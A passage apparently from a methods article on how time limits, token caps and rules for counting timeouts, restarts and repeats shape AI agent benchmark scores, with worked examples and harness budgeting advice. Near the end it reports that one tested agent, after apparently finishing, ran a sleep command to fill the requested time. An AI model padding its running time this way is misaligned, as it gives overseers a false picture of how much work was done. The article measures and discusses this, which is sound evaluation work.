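The effect of a limit may also depend on whether it counts time or actions. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents could take up to 100 actions, so reasoning before an action did not count against the limit. Higher effort helped a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every task in 55% of its test episodes at low effort and in 100% at high effort. In *LOLPlay* (2026), agents played the video game League of Legends, which keeps running while the model reasons. None of the three models completed more tasks at high effort than at low, and GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 at low effort but only 6 at high effort.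 We would expect this pattern if longer reasoning hurts performance only when the clock is running. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and *LOLPlay* cautions that its results do not establish delay as the cause.

### The dispute over a token cap

A token cap can distort scores much as a time limit does. Epoch AI tested the same open models on the same multiple-choice questions through different providers, and counted errors as wrong answers. The scores differed by provider for every model, and truncated responses were one of several causes. Some providers cut responses off at a lower token cap than they advertised. Testing gpt-oss-120b properly required more than 32,000 tokens, and several providers allowed fewer. A few responses also hit a 10-minute timeout.

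The best-known argument about such caps began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on increasingly hard puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, accuracy fell to zero. The models also began to reason less as the puzzles approached that point, although they were well below their cap of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to reason had a fundamental limit.

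In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiment had measured how much the models could write. Solving the puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list all of them. Each move takes about 10 tokens, and each added disk roughly doubles the length of the list.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
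| 9 | 511 | 5,110 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 disks or more, the list doesn't fit under the cap, so a score of zero was certain and gives no information about the model. But most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, when the list would have used less than a tenth of the cap. The first version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step of their reasoning, which would have exhausted the cap at six or seven disks. Several readers pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the cap.

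The revised reply argues instead that the models chose to stop. It cites a replication posted on Twitter in which a model broke off a long solution "to avoid making this too long". This fits Shojaee and colleagues' observation that the models reasoned less on the hardest puzzles. The two sides therefore agree on much of the behavior but disagree about what it means. Stopping early is a failure if the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out a long procedure exactly, but it shows little about whether the model understands the procedure.

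To test understanding separately, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen notes that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that a model can express the method compactly, but not that it could follow the method for thousands of moves. The models may also have remembered the program, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

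Small errors could also explain the result, even if the model neither hit a cap nor decided to stop. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.999 and never corrects an error, its chance of producing a flawless list of moves for nine disks is 0.999⁵¹¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a probability of 0.9999, the chance is about 60%, so a tiny difference in reliability could look like a sudden collapse.

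A second puzzle in the study, about ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain rules, had a flaw that no token allowance could have fixed. According to Lawsen, the versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three have no solution, yet the scoring program gave models zero for failing to find one. As with the 13-disk puzzle, a reader who saw only the scores would have mistaken an impossible demand for a weakness of the model.

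### When a time limit belongs in the test

Slowness is often a real defect, so removing every time limit would not generally make benchmarks more accurate. A customer waiting for a reply or an analyst with a queue of suspicious links can't use an answer that arrives an hour late. Li and colleagues accept that their rankings partly reflect how much an agent can achieve in a fixed time. Xu and colleagues measure this deliberately to test whether agents can divide a budget between exploring, running experiments and refining the result.

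An accuracy test with no time limit can rate two effort settings as equal even when one takes more than twice as long. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, Gemini 3.8 Flash fully completed five tasks at every effort setting. On these tasks, it averaged 1,291 seconds at low effort and 3,024 seconds at high effort. The harness also affects running time. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.6% in Codex and 81.6% with a simpler agent, which took about half as long.

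Extra time also costs money. In the three-hour runs of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the last hour accounted for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solutions. A solution found in the third hour cost about $708, compared with $90 in the first. Li and colleagues treat this ratio as an upper bound because they did not include providers' discounts for repeated text. An organization that would not pay for the third hour has good reason to prefer the one-hour ranking.

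This argument is strongest when the limit matches a deadline that somebody has, which it often doesn't. Li and colleagues set their limit at three hours to control the cost of the experiment. That is reasonable, but the results are of little help in choosing a model for a user who has 20 minutes or a whole weekend. Running time also depends on the provider's servers, so a company that plans to run hy4 on its own faster hardware would learn little from the model's rank under a one-hour limit.

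Anthropic makes a similar point about memory. Tight limits reward economical methods, while generous ones reward agents that can use large resources well. Both are worth testing, but a single score is hard to interpret if nobody states the limit. Some rankings hold under different limits. GPT-6 Astra led the long-task benchmark after three hours. It also led when every model had the same number of steps, solving 22 tasks in the first 50 steps compared with 14 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its first place doesn't depend on fast servers. hy4's fourth place, however, depends on having three hours.

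## How should a run that timed out be counted?

Even when every agent has the same time limit, the evaluator has to decide how to count runs that timed out, and this decision can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks once, with 30 minutes per task. Model A solves 60 tasks, answers 35 incorrectly and times out on 5. Model B solves 55, answers 15 incorrectly and times out on 30.

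| Treatment of timeouts | Model A | Model B | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60% | 55% | How many tasks the model solves within 30 minutes |
| Drop them | 63% (60 of 95) | 79% (55 of 70) | How often the model is right when it finishes |
| Treat their outcome as unknown | 60–65% | 55–85% | How many tasks the model might solve if every run could finish |

The first score suits someone with a 30-minute deadline. The second is useful to an analyst who has a finished answer and wants to know how far to trust it, but it misleads anyone who reads it as the share of tasks the model can solve. In the third row, the low end of each range assumes that every timed-out run would have failed, and the high end assumes that every one would have succeeded. The ranges overlap, so the data don't show which model would solve more tasks without a limit. But whatever happened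 to A's five timed-out runs, B would come out ahead if at least 11 of its 30 had succeeded, and behind if fewer than 5 had.

*SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, counts crashed runs and runs that exceed 100 steps as failures. It describes its treatment of crashes as conservative. That is true for a single model, because the rule can only make its score too low. But the rule can bias a comparison, since it could lower B's score by as much as 30 points and A's by no more than 5.

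### Why dropping timeouts raises the score

Dropping the timed-out runs gives the same score as assuming they would have succeeded as often as the finished ones. For B, that adds about 24 successes. The assumption would be reasonable if the time limit ended runs at random, but the limit ends long runs, which are more often wrong.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared the lengths of right and wrong responses on six sets of mathematics problems. Longer responses were much more likely to be wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the cap of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, as one would expect if the cap cut them off. But the risk of error also rose with length among complete responses well below the cap, so truncation can't be the whole explanation.

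Hochlehnert and colleagues pooled easy and hard problems, so the pattern may arise largely because hard problems lead to long responses, and it doesn't show that extra reasoning causes errors. This hardly matters for the counting rule, because an evaluator who drops long runs removes hard problems from the score either way. The models in the study were small and are now old.

The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) stops each run after five hours and grades whatever files the agent has produced.

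| Difficulty tier | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the limit | 3.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Mean score of those runs | 39.2 | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| Mean score of other runs | 48.6 | 25.9 | 7.0 |

Agents timed out twice as often in the hardest tier, Last-Exam, as in the other two. Within each tier, the timed-out runs scored lower than the rest, although the interruption itself may account for part of that difference. Dropping the timed-out runs from all tiers would raise the mean score only from 32.7 to 33.2, because 3.8% of runs reached the limit. The distortion from dropping them grows with the share of timeouts, which is why it is so large for B.

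Dropping timeouts also gives a model a higher score for timing out than for answering wrong. If B had timed out on the 15 tasks it got wrong, it would have scored 100% while still solving only 55 tasks.

### What a timed-out agent leaves behind

An evaluator can often learn more about a timed-out run by inspecting it, because the agent may have finished the work and still been checking it, as in the video task where two of three timed-out runs received full marks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) graded timed-out runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1 on the state the agent left the machine in, and 11.8% of them passed. If A's and B's timed-out runs passed at that rate, A's score would rise to 60.6% and B's to 58.5%. This grading works for tasks that leave behind a file or a changed system, but a task that calls for a final reply may leave nothing to grade.

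*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) reports timeouts as a separate outcome. Agents were given simulated power grids for which the standard power-flow calculation fails to reach a solution. An agent tries to fix the grid by changing one generator, switch or transformer setting at a time. A run ends when the agent succeeds, after ten attempted changes, or after 2,400 seconds.

Timeouts count as failures in the success rate, but Mansutti and colleagues leave them out of their analysis of how agents use up the ten attempts, because the record of a timed-out run is incomplete. For these runs, they report how many attempts the agent had left and how many model calls it made per change to the grid. They call timed-out runs in which the agent never changed the grid "zero-action timeouts" and treat them as a further category.

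On the smaller of the two grids, every agent that timed out had only one to three attempts left, but a zero-action timeout is almost no evidence of how good the agent's changes would have been. An evaluator could reasonably treat most of B's 30 timeouts as near-failures if B had only one to three attempts left each time. If they were all zero-action timeouts, the range would still be 55–85%. Mansutti and colleagues ran each combination of model, design and grid problem only once, so a particular timeout may have been bad luck.

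### Tasks solved by time *t*

Statisticians call a timed-out run right-censored. The run ended before the agent solved the task, so the analyst knows only that any solution would have taken longer than the limit. The same problem arises in medical studies when some patients are still alive at the end.

A wrong answer isn't censored, because the run is over and the agent will never solve the task. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, likewise treats a timeout as censored, since the robot was still working, but records the time to success as infinite if the robot loses an object for good. Treating wrong answers as censored inflates the estimated success rate. Suppose all 15 of B's wrong answers came before its first right one. An evaluator who censored them would estimate that B solves 55 of 85 tasks, or 65%, within the limit, when it solved 55 of 100.

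With this distinction in place, an evaluator can plot the share of tasks solved by each time *t*. Here are possible figures for the two models:

| Time *t* | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40% | 10% |
| 10 minutes | 52% | 25% |
| 20 minutes | 58% | 43% |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 55% |

A leads at every point, but in the last ten minutes it solved only 2 more tasks while B solved 12. B might overtake A soon after the 30-minute mark, or its progress might stop there. The data end at the limit, so any extension of the curve is a guess. The curve also lets analysts compare runs with different limits, as the half-hourly grades did in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. If another team gave B an hour, its score at 30 minutes is the one to compare with A's 60%, provided B did not plan for the longer limit.

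Runs sometimes stop at different times for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose 100 agents start work, and 40 solve the task within ten minutes. A power cut then ends 20 of the remaining 60 runs. Of the 40 agents that continue, 10 solve the task by minute 20, and the others are still working. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool for censored data, applies this one-in-four success rate to all 60 runs that were unsolved at minute ten. That adds 15 successes to the first 40, so the estimated success rate by minute 20 is 55%. Counting the interrupted runs as failures would give 50%. Dropping them would give 62.5%, because all 20 were among the slower runs.

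*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this estimator with steps instead of minutes and treats any episode unfinished by step 20 as censored. The method is valid only if the interruption is unrelated to how the run would have ended. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) accepts that a step limit fixed in advance meets this condition. It excludes runs that ended because the harness couldn't parse the model's output, since a parsing failure may be a sign that the run was going badly.

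The only way to learn what happens after the limit is to raise it. Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times the original limit on Terminal-Bench, where more than half of the failed runs had ended in a timeout. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in a simpler harness, Terminus-2. With the longer limit this gap closed, and for GPT-5.4 mini a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. Terminus-2 had mostly made the models slower, but an evaluator with only the standard scores could have concluded that it made them less capable.

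The curves of some smaller models, such as Gemma 4 31B, still flattened at a lower level, even though few of their runs were timing out by that point. Most of the tasks those models left unsolved were beyond their ability in that setup.

### Average run time with a penalty

Competitions between solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to logical or mathematical problems, often combine speed and success in one number. The usual choice is the penalized average run time, or PAR. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a method for tuning such programs, defines it as the mean run time when each unsuccessful run counts as a fixed multiple *k* of the limit *L*:

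PAR-*k* = (total time of successful runs + *k* × *L* × number of unsuccessful runs) / number of runs.

Suppose A averages 6 minutes on the tasks it solves and B averages 13. A third model, C, solves 55 tasks, the same number as B, but takes only 2 minutes for each. If wrong answers and timeouts both count as unsuccessful, the models get these scores in minutes (lower is better).

| Penalty | A | B | C |
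|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 15.6 | 20.7 | 14.6 |
| *k* = 2 | 27.6 | 34.2 | 28.1 |
| *k* = 10 | 123.6 | 142.2 | 136.1 |

C wins with a penalty factor of 1, and A wins with 2 or 10. These factors count an unsolved task as 30 minutes, one hour or five hours, and the right choice can't be determined from the data. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) calls the factor arbitrary and notes that the 2021 SAT Competition, a contest for logic solvers, used 2. A high factor suits users for whom a timeout is much worse than a slow answer. *Run2Survive* (2020) points out that a program can be faster on average and still time out more often. For example, a program that takes one minute in nine runs out of ten and 30 minutes in the other averages 3.9 minutes, so it is faster on average than a program that always takes nine minutes. But under a ten-minute limit, the first program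 times out in 10% of runs and the second never does.

PAR scores computed with different time limits aren't comparable. A solver that needs 11 minutes for every problem has a PAR-2 of 20 minutes under a 10-minute limit and 11 minutes under a 12-minute limit, even though its speed hasn't changed.

Evaluators can at least check whether the choice of penalty factor matters. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compared three methods on 240 problems using factors of 1, 2 and 10, and the methods ranked in the same order each time. The best method solved 213 problems and the others solved 175 and 89, so no plausible factor would have changed the winner.

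Reporting the median run time avoids the penalty but can hide the timeouts altogether. In early experiments for *ParamILS*, tuning for the lowest median produced settings that timed out on a large share of the problems, though always fewer than half. An agent could time out on 30% of its runs, as B does, without changing its median.

### Restarting and resuming

Rerunning only the timed-out tasks gives a model a second attempt at those tasks but not at the ones it answered wrongly. Suppose that on every task B has a 55% chance of a right answer, a 15% chance of a wrong one and a 30% chance of a timeout. Restarting its 30 timed-out runs once adds 16.5 successes on average and raises its score from 55% to 71.5%. If A's chances are also the same on every task, restarting its five timed-out runs adds only 3 successes on average and raises its score from 60% to 63%. B now leads by 8.5 points,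 although it has not improved. If the evaluator keeps restarting until every run finishes, B's expected score is 55/70, or 79%, the same as if the timeouts had been dropped.

The gain is smaller when the same hard tasks time out every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much extra draws add in practice. One coding agent solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt, and solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts. In general, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

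1 − *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₖ,

where each *q* is the chance that an attempt fails after all the earlier ones have failed. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, five independent attempts would solve 88% of them. The real figure is much lower because the tasks still unsolved after each attempt are the harder ones.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) shows this bias clearly. The study estimates an agent's chance of success from a given point in a run by continuing the run from there many times. It excluded 178 continuations in which a watchdog or the operating system had intervened, and replaced them with new ones. Most came from a single task in which the natural but wrong fix creates an endless loop, so continuations with this mistake were especially likely to be replaced. According to the paper, the replacements could only raise its estimate for that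 task.

Resuming a timed-out run from where it stopped doesn't give the agent a fresh attempt, because it keeps its earlier mistakes and the time it has already used still counts. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) uses this approach to compare methods for managing an agent's memory. For every method, a run that exceeds its limit without an answer resumes from its existing context, up to five times. This gives the agent more time, so the resulting score shouldn't be compared with scores from runs that stopped at the first timeout. The harness has to restore files and running programs as well as the conversation, or the agent resumes in a different situation.

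#### When the test setup is at fault

A restart is easier to defend if a fault in the test setup ended the run. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reruns only the runs whose outcome was decided by the setup, and records each rerun beside the original. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, counts timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures. If a provider's interface or the benchmark's own infrastructure fails, the benchmark continues the run or starts a new one. It selects which runs to count by when they finished and whether they were valid, never by their scores.

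Such faults are common enough for the classification to matter. *Accelerate Bench* scored 768 runs from eight agents and left another 349 unscored because of an interruption, an unclear error or a grading problem. Buchanan and colleagues filtered out about 27% of their runs for similar reasons.

A timeout label doesn't always make the cause clear. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), where agents assess software vulnerabilities, 98.2% of runs finished within ten minutes, and two models accounted for most of the timeouts. Manual inspection showed that Kimi K2.6 mainly ran out of time during long analyses of large code collections, while MiniMax-M2.7 mostly did so waiting for slow replies from its provider. More time would have helped both models, but only MiniMax would have gained much from a faster server.

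Even a purely external fault can bias a sample toward short runs. If a provider's service has a 1% chance of failing each minute, a 10-minute run has about a 10% chance of being interrupted and a 60-minute run about 45%. An evaluator who replaces interrupted runs with new ones will have too many short runs, which are more often correct. Continuing the interrupted runs avoids this bias.

### How many repeats are enough?

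A five-point gap between A and B could be due to chance under any counting rule. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. Within a combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, at temperature 0 as well as at higher settings.

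In two runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The "Let me search" run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other run searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The number of repeats an evaluator needs depends on the spread and on the size of the difference to be detected. For a conventional test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each model needs about

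*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

repeats of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between repeats and δ is the difference. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of two points takes 9 repeats per model and detecting one point takes 36.

A and B attempted only 100 tasks. With a fifth as many tasks, σ would be about √5 times as large, or 3.4 points, if the tasks were otherwise similar. Two equally good models would then differ by at least five points in about three of every ten comparisons, and confirming a real five-point difference would take about eight repeats. But repeats don't correct a biased counting rule. An evaluator who dropped B's timeouts from all eight repeats would still get about 79%, with a smaller margin of error.

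Repeats can also show whether B's 30 timeouts come from 30 tasks that it never finishes in time or from a 30% risk on every task. A single run of each task can't distinguish these cases, which call for different remedies. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across repeats, although the software started in an identical state each time. An evaluator who had seen only the zero might have concluded that the agent couldn't do the task.

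## How should time budgets be set, and can an agent keep to one?

If only one run in a hundred times out, the choice of counting rule can change a score by at most about a point. An evaluator can avoid most of these counting problems by setting a limit that few runs reach. Running times vary so much that the evaluator has to measure some to find that limit. The harness then has to divide the time among model calls, tools and a final report.

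### Finding a limit by experiment

To choose a limit, run a sample of tasks with far more time than they should need, and record when each run finishes and whether its answer is right. The records show what any shorter limit would have done. Here are invented results for 200 runs with a two-hour limit:

| Limit | Runs finished | Runs finished and correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 48% | 41% |
| 10 minutes | 71% | 60% |
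| 20 minutes | 88% | 72% |
| 30 minutes | 94% | 75% |
| 60 minutes | 98% | 76% |
| 120 minutes | 99% | 76% |

Raising the limit from 30 minutes to an hour adds two correct runs, well within ordinary variation. An evaluator who cares only about the score could choose 30 minutes. (Terminal-Bench's maintainers chose eight hours after a similar trial.) A security analyst might prefer an hour, because it truncates 4 of the 200 runs rather than 12, and each truncated run can lead to a false "not observed".

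A small trial can miss the slow runs. With 20 runs, there is a 36% chance that none comes from the slowest 5%, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. One trial run is also not enough to set a limit for a particular task. If runs are independent and conditions stay the same, a limit equal to the first run's time would stop the next run about half the time, because either run is equally likely to be the longer one.

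The best time limit and the best model can also depend on how fast the tools are. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models of six sizes play text adventure games under time limits, with different delays after each action. In one game with no added delay and a budget of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter one because it was faster and could take more turns. When each action took about 50 seconds, models of all sizes took a similar number of turns, and the largest scored best in all four games. A team that tests with fast tools could therefore choose the wrong model if its production tools are slow.

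Extra time also helped more on some tasks than on others. Scores in the games kept rising as the budget grew, but in four machine-learning tasks the first few attempts mostly determined the result, and more time made little difference.

### Counting only the time spent working

A clock limit calibrated at a quiet hour may be too short at a busy one. A limit on working time helps, because it leaves out most waiting. According to UK AISI, Inspect subtracts the time a run spends on:

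- waiting for a free model connection or sandbox;
- model requests that fail and have to be retried, and the pauses before the retries;
- batch requests that are waiting for submission;
- approval of a tool call, by a person or a model;
- waiting for a person to answer a question.

Overlapping waits count once. If a 30-minute run spends 12 minutes on failed requests and 5 minutes on approvals, and 2 of those minutes overlap, it has waited for 15 minutes and worked for 15.

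Parallel work complicates this. If one part of an agent waits while another runs a model request, a tool call or an ordinary sandbox command, Inspect counts the whole run as working. But if an agent starts a software build in the background and the harness then waits eight minutes for a person to approve the next command, none of those minutes count as working time, even if the build runs throughout. Inspect may also fail to count commands that an agent inside the sandbox runs on its own.

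Recorded working time can also be too high. Some providers don't report how long the successful request took, so time spent on retries hidden inside the client library counts as working time. Two models with the same working-time limit may have different amounts of usable time, depending on their providers.

Inspect also checks the working limit only at certain points, such as when the agent calls the model, so a long command can run past it. For these reasons, UK AISI advises developers to always set a clock limit too, and gives the example of a 10-minute working limit with a 30-minute clock limit.

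The clock limit matters most when a provider is failing. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, Inspect by default retries a model request indefinitely after a recoverable error. The pauses between retries start at 3 seconds and grow to about 25 minutes by the tenth. If the pauses double each time, the first ten total 51 minutes, none of which counts as working time.

### Dividing up ten minutes

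Each inner limit should expire before the limit around it. Otherwise the outer limit ends the run, and the agent cannot respond to the failed call. Default settings can break this rule. For most of the providers that UK AISI lists, Inspect allows 60 seconds to establish a connection and 600 seconds for the rest of the request, so one stuck request could use up a 10-minute run.

Retries at different levels also multiply. The OpenAI and Anthropic client packages each retry a failed request twice by default. If a harness also makes three attempts, one model call can turn into nine requests, which would take nine minutes at 60 seconds each.

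Here is one way to divide 600 seconds:

| Part of the run | Limit | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 500 s | All the steps before the final report |
| Each model call | 85 s | Two attempts of up to 40 s, with a 5 s pause between them |
| Each tool call | 60 s | Up to 50 s for the command and 10 s to stop it and collect its output |
| Final report | 80 s | One model call, with no retry |
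| Saving | 20 s | Files and the log |

The model and tool limits apply within the 500 seconds. Both attempts and the pause between them count toward the same 85 seconds, so a retry can't extend a step. The investigation has room for three of the slowest possible steps, at 145 seconds each, or 20 typical steps if those take 25 seconds each.

Fixed limits alone can fail near the end of an investigation. Suppose a step begins at 440 seconds, its first model call times out at 480, and after a pause only 15 seconds of the investigation remain. A second 40-second attempt would run 25 seconds into the time reserved for the report. The harness should therefore give each call its usual limit or the time remaining, whichever is shorter. If too little time remains to be useful, it should skip the call and start the report. This check is especially important before an action that changes something. For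 example, an agent with 15 seconds left shouldn't send a payment that usually takes 20 seconds to confirm.

If the report call also fails, the harness can fill in a template from its records. In the earlier example of ten suspicious pages, the resulting report would list the pages the agent examined and the pages it did not reach.

The code has to catch the timeout in the right place. In Inspect, a developer can put a time limit around a block of code that contains many model calls. When the limit expires, Inspect cancels the work inside the block and raises a timeout error where the block began, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*. A program that checks for errors only around individual model calls won't catch it, and may end without writing its report. But if a sub-agent runs as a tool with its own limit, the main agent receives a message that the limit has expired and can continue.

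Very short inner limits can cause false timeouts. Many client packages allow only 5 seconds to establish a connection. During an evaluation, the harness may be busy with other computation for several seconds, and the limit can expire even though the operating system has already made the connection. UK AISI chose 60 seconds to avoid this.

### Slow jobs and repeated requests

An agent can run a 20-minute job despite a 60-second tool limit by starting it in the background. The tool immediately returns an identifier, which the agent or the harness then uses to check the job's status repeatedly, a process called polling. If one of these checks times out, the job is unaffected.

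The harness should usually do the polling. If the model checks a 20-minute job every 10 seconds, it makes 120 calls, each of which adds text to the prompt. The harness can check just as often and call the model only when the job finishes or time runs short. At that rate, it detects completion an average of about 5 seconds late. The harness should also tell the agent how long the job has been running and how much time the agent has left. The agent in *InnovatorBench* that killed a 10-hour training job when it had about 21 hours left might have decided differently if it had seen both figures together.

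After each step of a long run, the harness can also save a checkpoint containing the conversation, files, job identifiers and time already used. If the harness crashes during the ninth step, the agent can resume from that step instead of starting over. Without the record of time used, the resumed run would get a full new budget.

A checkpoint can't show whether an action in progress at the time of the crash took effect. An idempotency key solves this if the service accepts one, but the harness has to handle the key in the right order:

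1. Create the key.
2. Save it in the checkpoint.
3. Send the request with the key.
4. Use the same key for every retry.

If the harness sends the request before saving the key, a crash between the two steps loses the key. The resumed agent then creates a new one, and the service treats the retry as a new request, so the customer may pay twice.

Some retries are safe even without a key. Inspect's connection settings include one automatic retry that applies only to establishing the connection. No request has been sent at that point, so the retry can't repeat an action.

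### Can an agent tell how long it has taken?

A model has no built-in measure of elapsed time as it generates text. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) compares four models' estimates of how long they would take on 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text, with the actual times. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The median estimates of two small open models were closer to the actual times, but their estimates did not correlate significantly with how long the tasks took.

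The models' estimates were little better after they had finished the tasks. GPT-4o estimated an average of 42 seconds for tasks that took 8. In six longer tasks with tools, it estimated "30 seconds" for work that had taken ten minutes.

Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. On 11 pairs in which the seemingly harder task was quicker, GPT-5 was right only twice. This suggests that it judged time by apparent difficulty, but the evidence is weak. If four models guess at random, there is about a 13% chance that at least one does this badly. Some pairs also had very similar running times, such as 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

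*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The agents were Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Before starting a task, these agents too usually overestimated how long they would take, and their estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. But the estimates were too low for about 17% of Sol's runs, 34% of Astra's and 37% of Fable's, so a developer who used them as time limits would have stopped those runs before they finished.

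These agents estimated their running time much more accurately after a task, as long as they could see timestamps and other clues in the record. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by 7%. When the researchers removed the clues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and those of Fable and Astra by a factor of about 2.6. The agents had mostly been reading the time from the record, which also helps explain the poor results in Garikaparthi's test, where the models had no timestamps.

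An agent that is given timestamps may still not use them sensibly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents notice that information has gone out of date. A user asks a follow-up question after a gap, and the agent must decide whether to call a tool again or answer from what it already has. A stock price may be out of date within minutes, while a published regulation usually stays current for much longer. The researchers scored the agents' choices by how well they matched those of human annotators, with guessing scoring 50%.

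The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. For most models, timestamps led to more tool calls whether or not the annotators wanted a fresh check, so the models became more cautious but not much better at judging when one was wanted. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the others. These are older models, and the test didn't involve deadlines, but it shows that a harness can supply the time without much improving an agent's decisions.

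### Asking an agent to work for a set time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents to work on each task for the whole of a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. They removed the benchmarks' own limits and kept the timer outside the sandbox, where the agent couldn't change it. Each agent attempted each task once at each of three requested durations. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested duration.

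| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. Switching harnesses on a smaller set of tasks changed this only slightly, so most of the difference came from the model.

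A clock didn't help when the agent checked it too late. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first looked at the clock. It said it was checking to pace itself, and it answered at the 15-minute mark. A harness can avoid this mistake by including the time used in every tool result, but it still can't update the agent during a long model call.

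The agents were told to fill a period rather than finish by a deadline. An agent that finishes a simple task early may be doing exactly what most users want. The difference also matters when choosing a hard limit, because all 101 of Astra's Codex runs that the paper lists individually went at least slightly over the requested time. A harness that enforced that time exactly would have stopped them all. It is therefore safer to tell the agent a time somewhat shorter than the real limit.

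An agent that ends on time may not have worked for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 Astra runs that ended on time, all on tasks with tools. Near the end of 11 runs, the agent was still changing its result or waiting for a job it needed. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. An analyst who assumes a one-hour run contains an hour of investigation could be badly wrong.

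Extra time did not raise scores on most tasks. The longest time requested was usually 16 times the shortest, but the agents scored higher on only 23% to 25% of tasks and the same on almost two-thirds. Some gains were large, such as on one computer task where Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Each task was run only once at each duration, so some of these differences will be due to chance.

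### What a forced answer costs

The harness can interrupt the agent's reasoning and prompt it for an answer, rather than relying on the agent to stop. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, tested this with 30 open models on mathematics problems. In one version, they cut off the response at a token limit. In the other, they stopped it 25 tokens earlier and added the text "Time's Up! Therefore, the final answer is:" to leave the model room to answer.

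At tight limits, the forced answer always beat the plain cutoff, but accuracy was often far below what the same models achieved with longer limits. The advantage disappeared once the limit was long enough for the models to finish. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to school-level problems. In the last column, the models were prompted to give a quick answer first and then check it.

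| Model | 4,096 tokens, step by step | 150 tokens, step by step | 150 tokens, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 94.8 | 39.0 | 82.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.9 | 56.3 | 88.8 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 95.5 | 45.7 | 60.9 |
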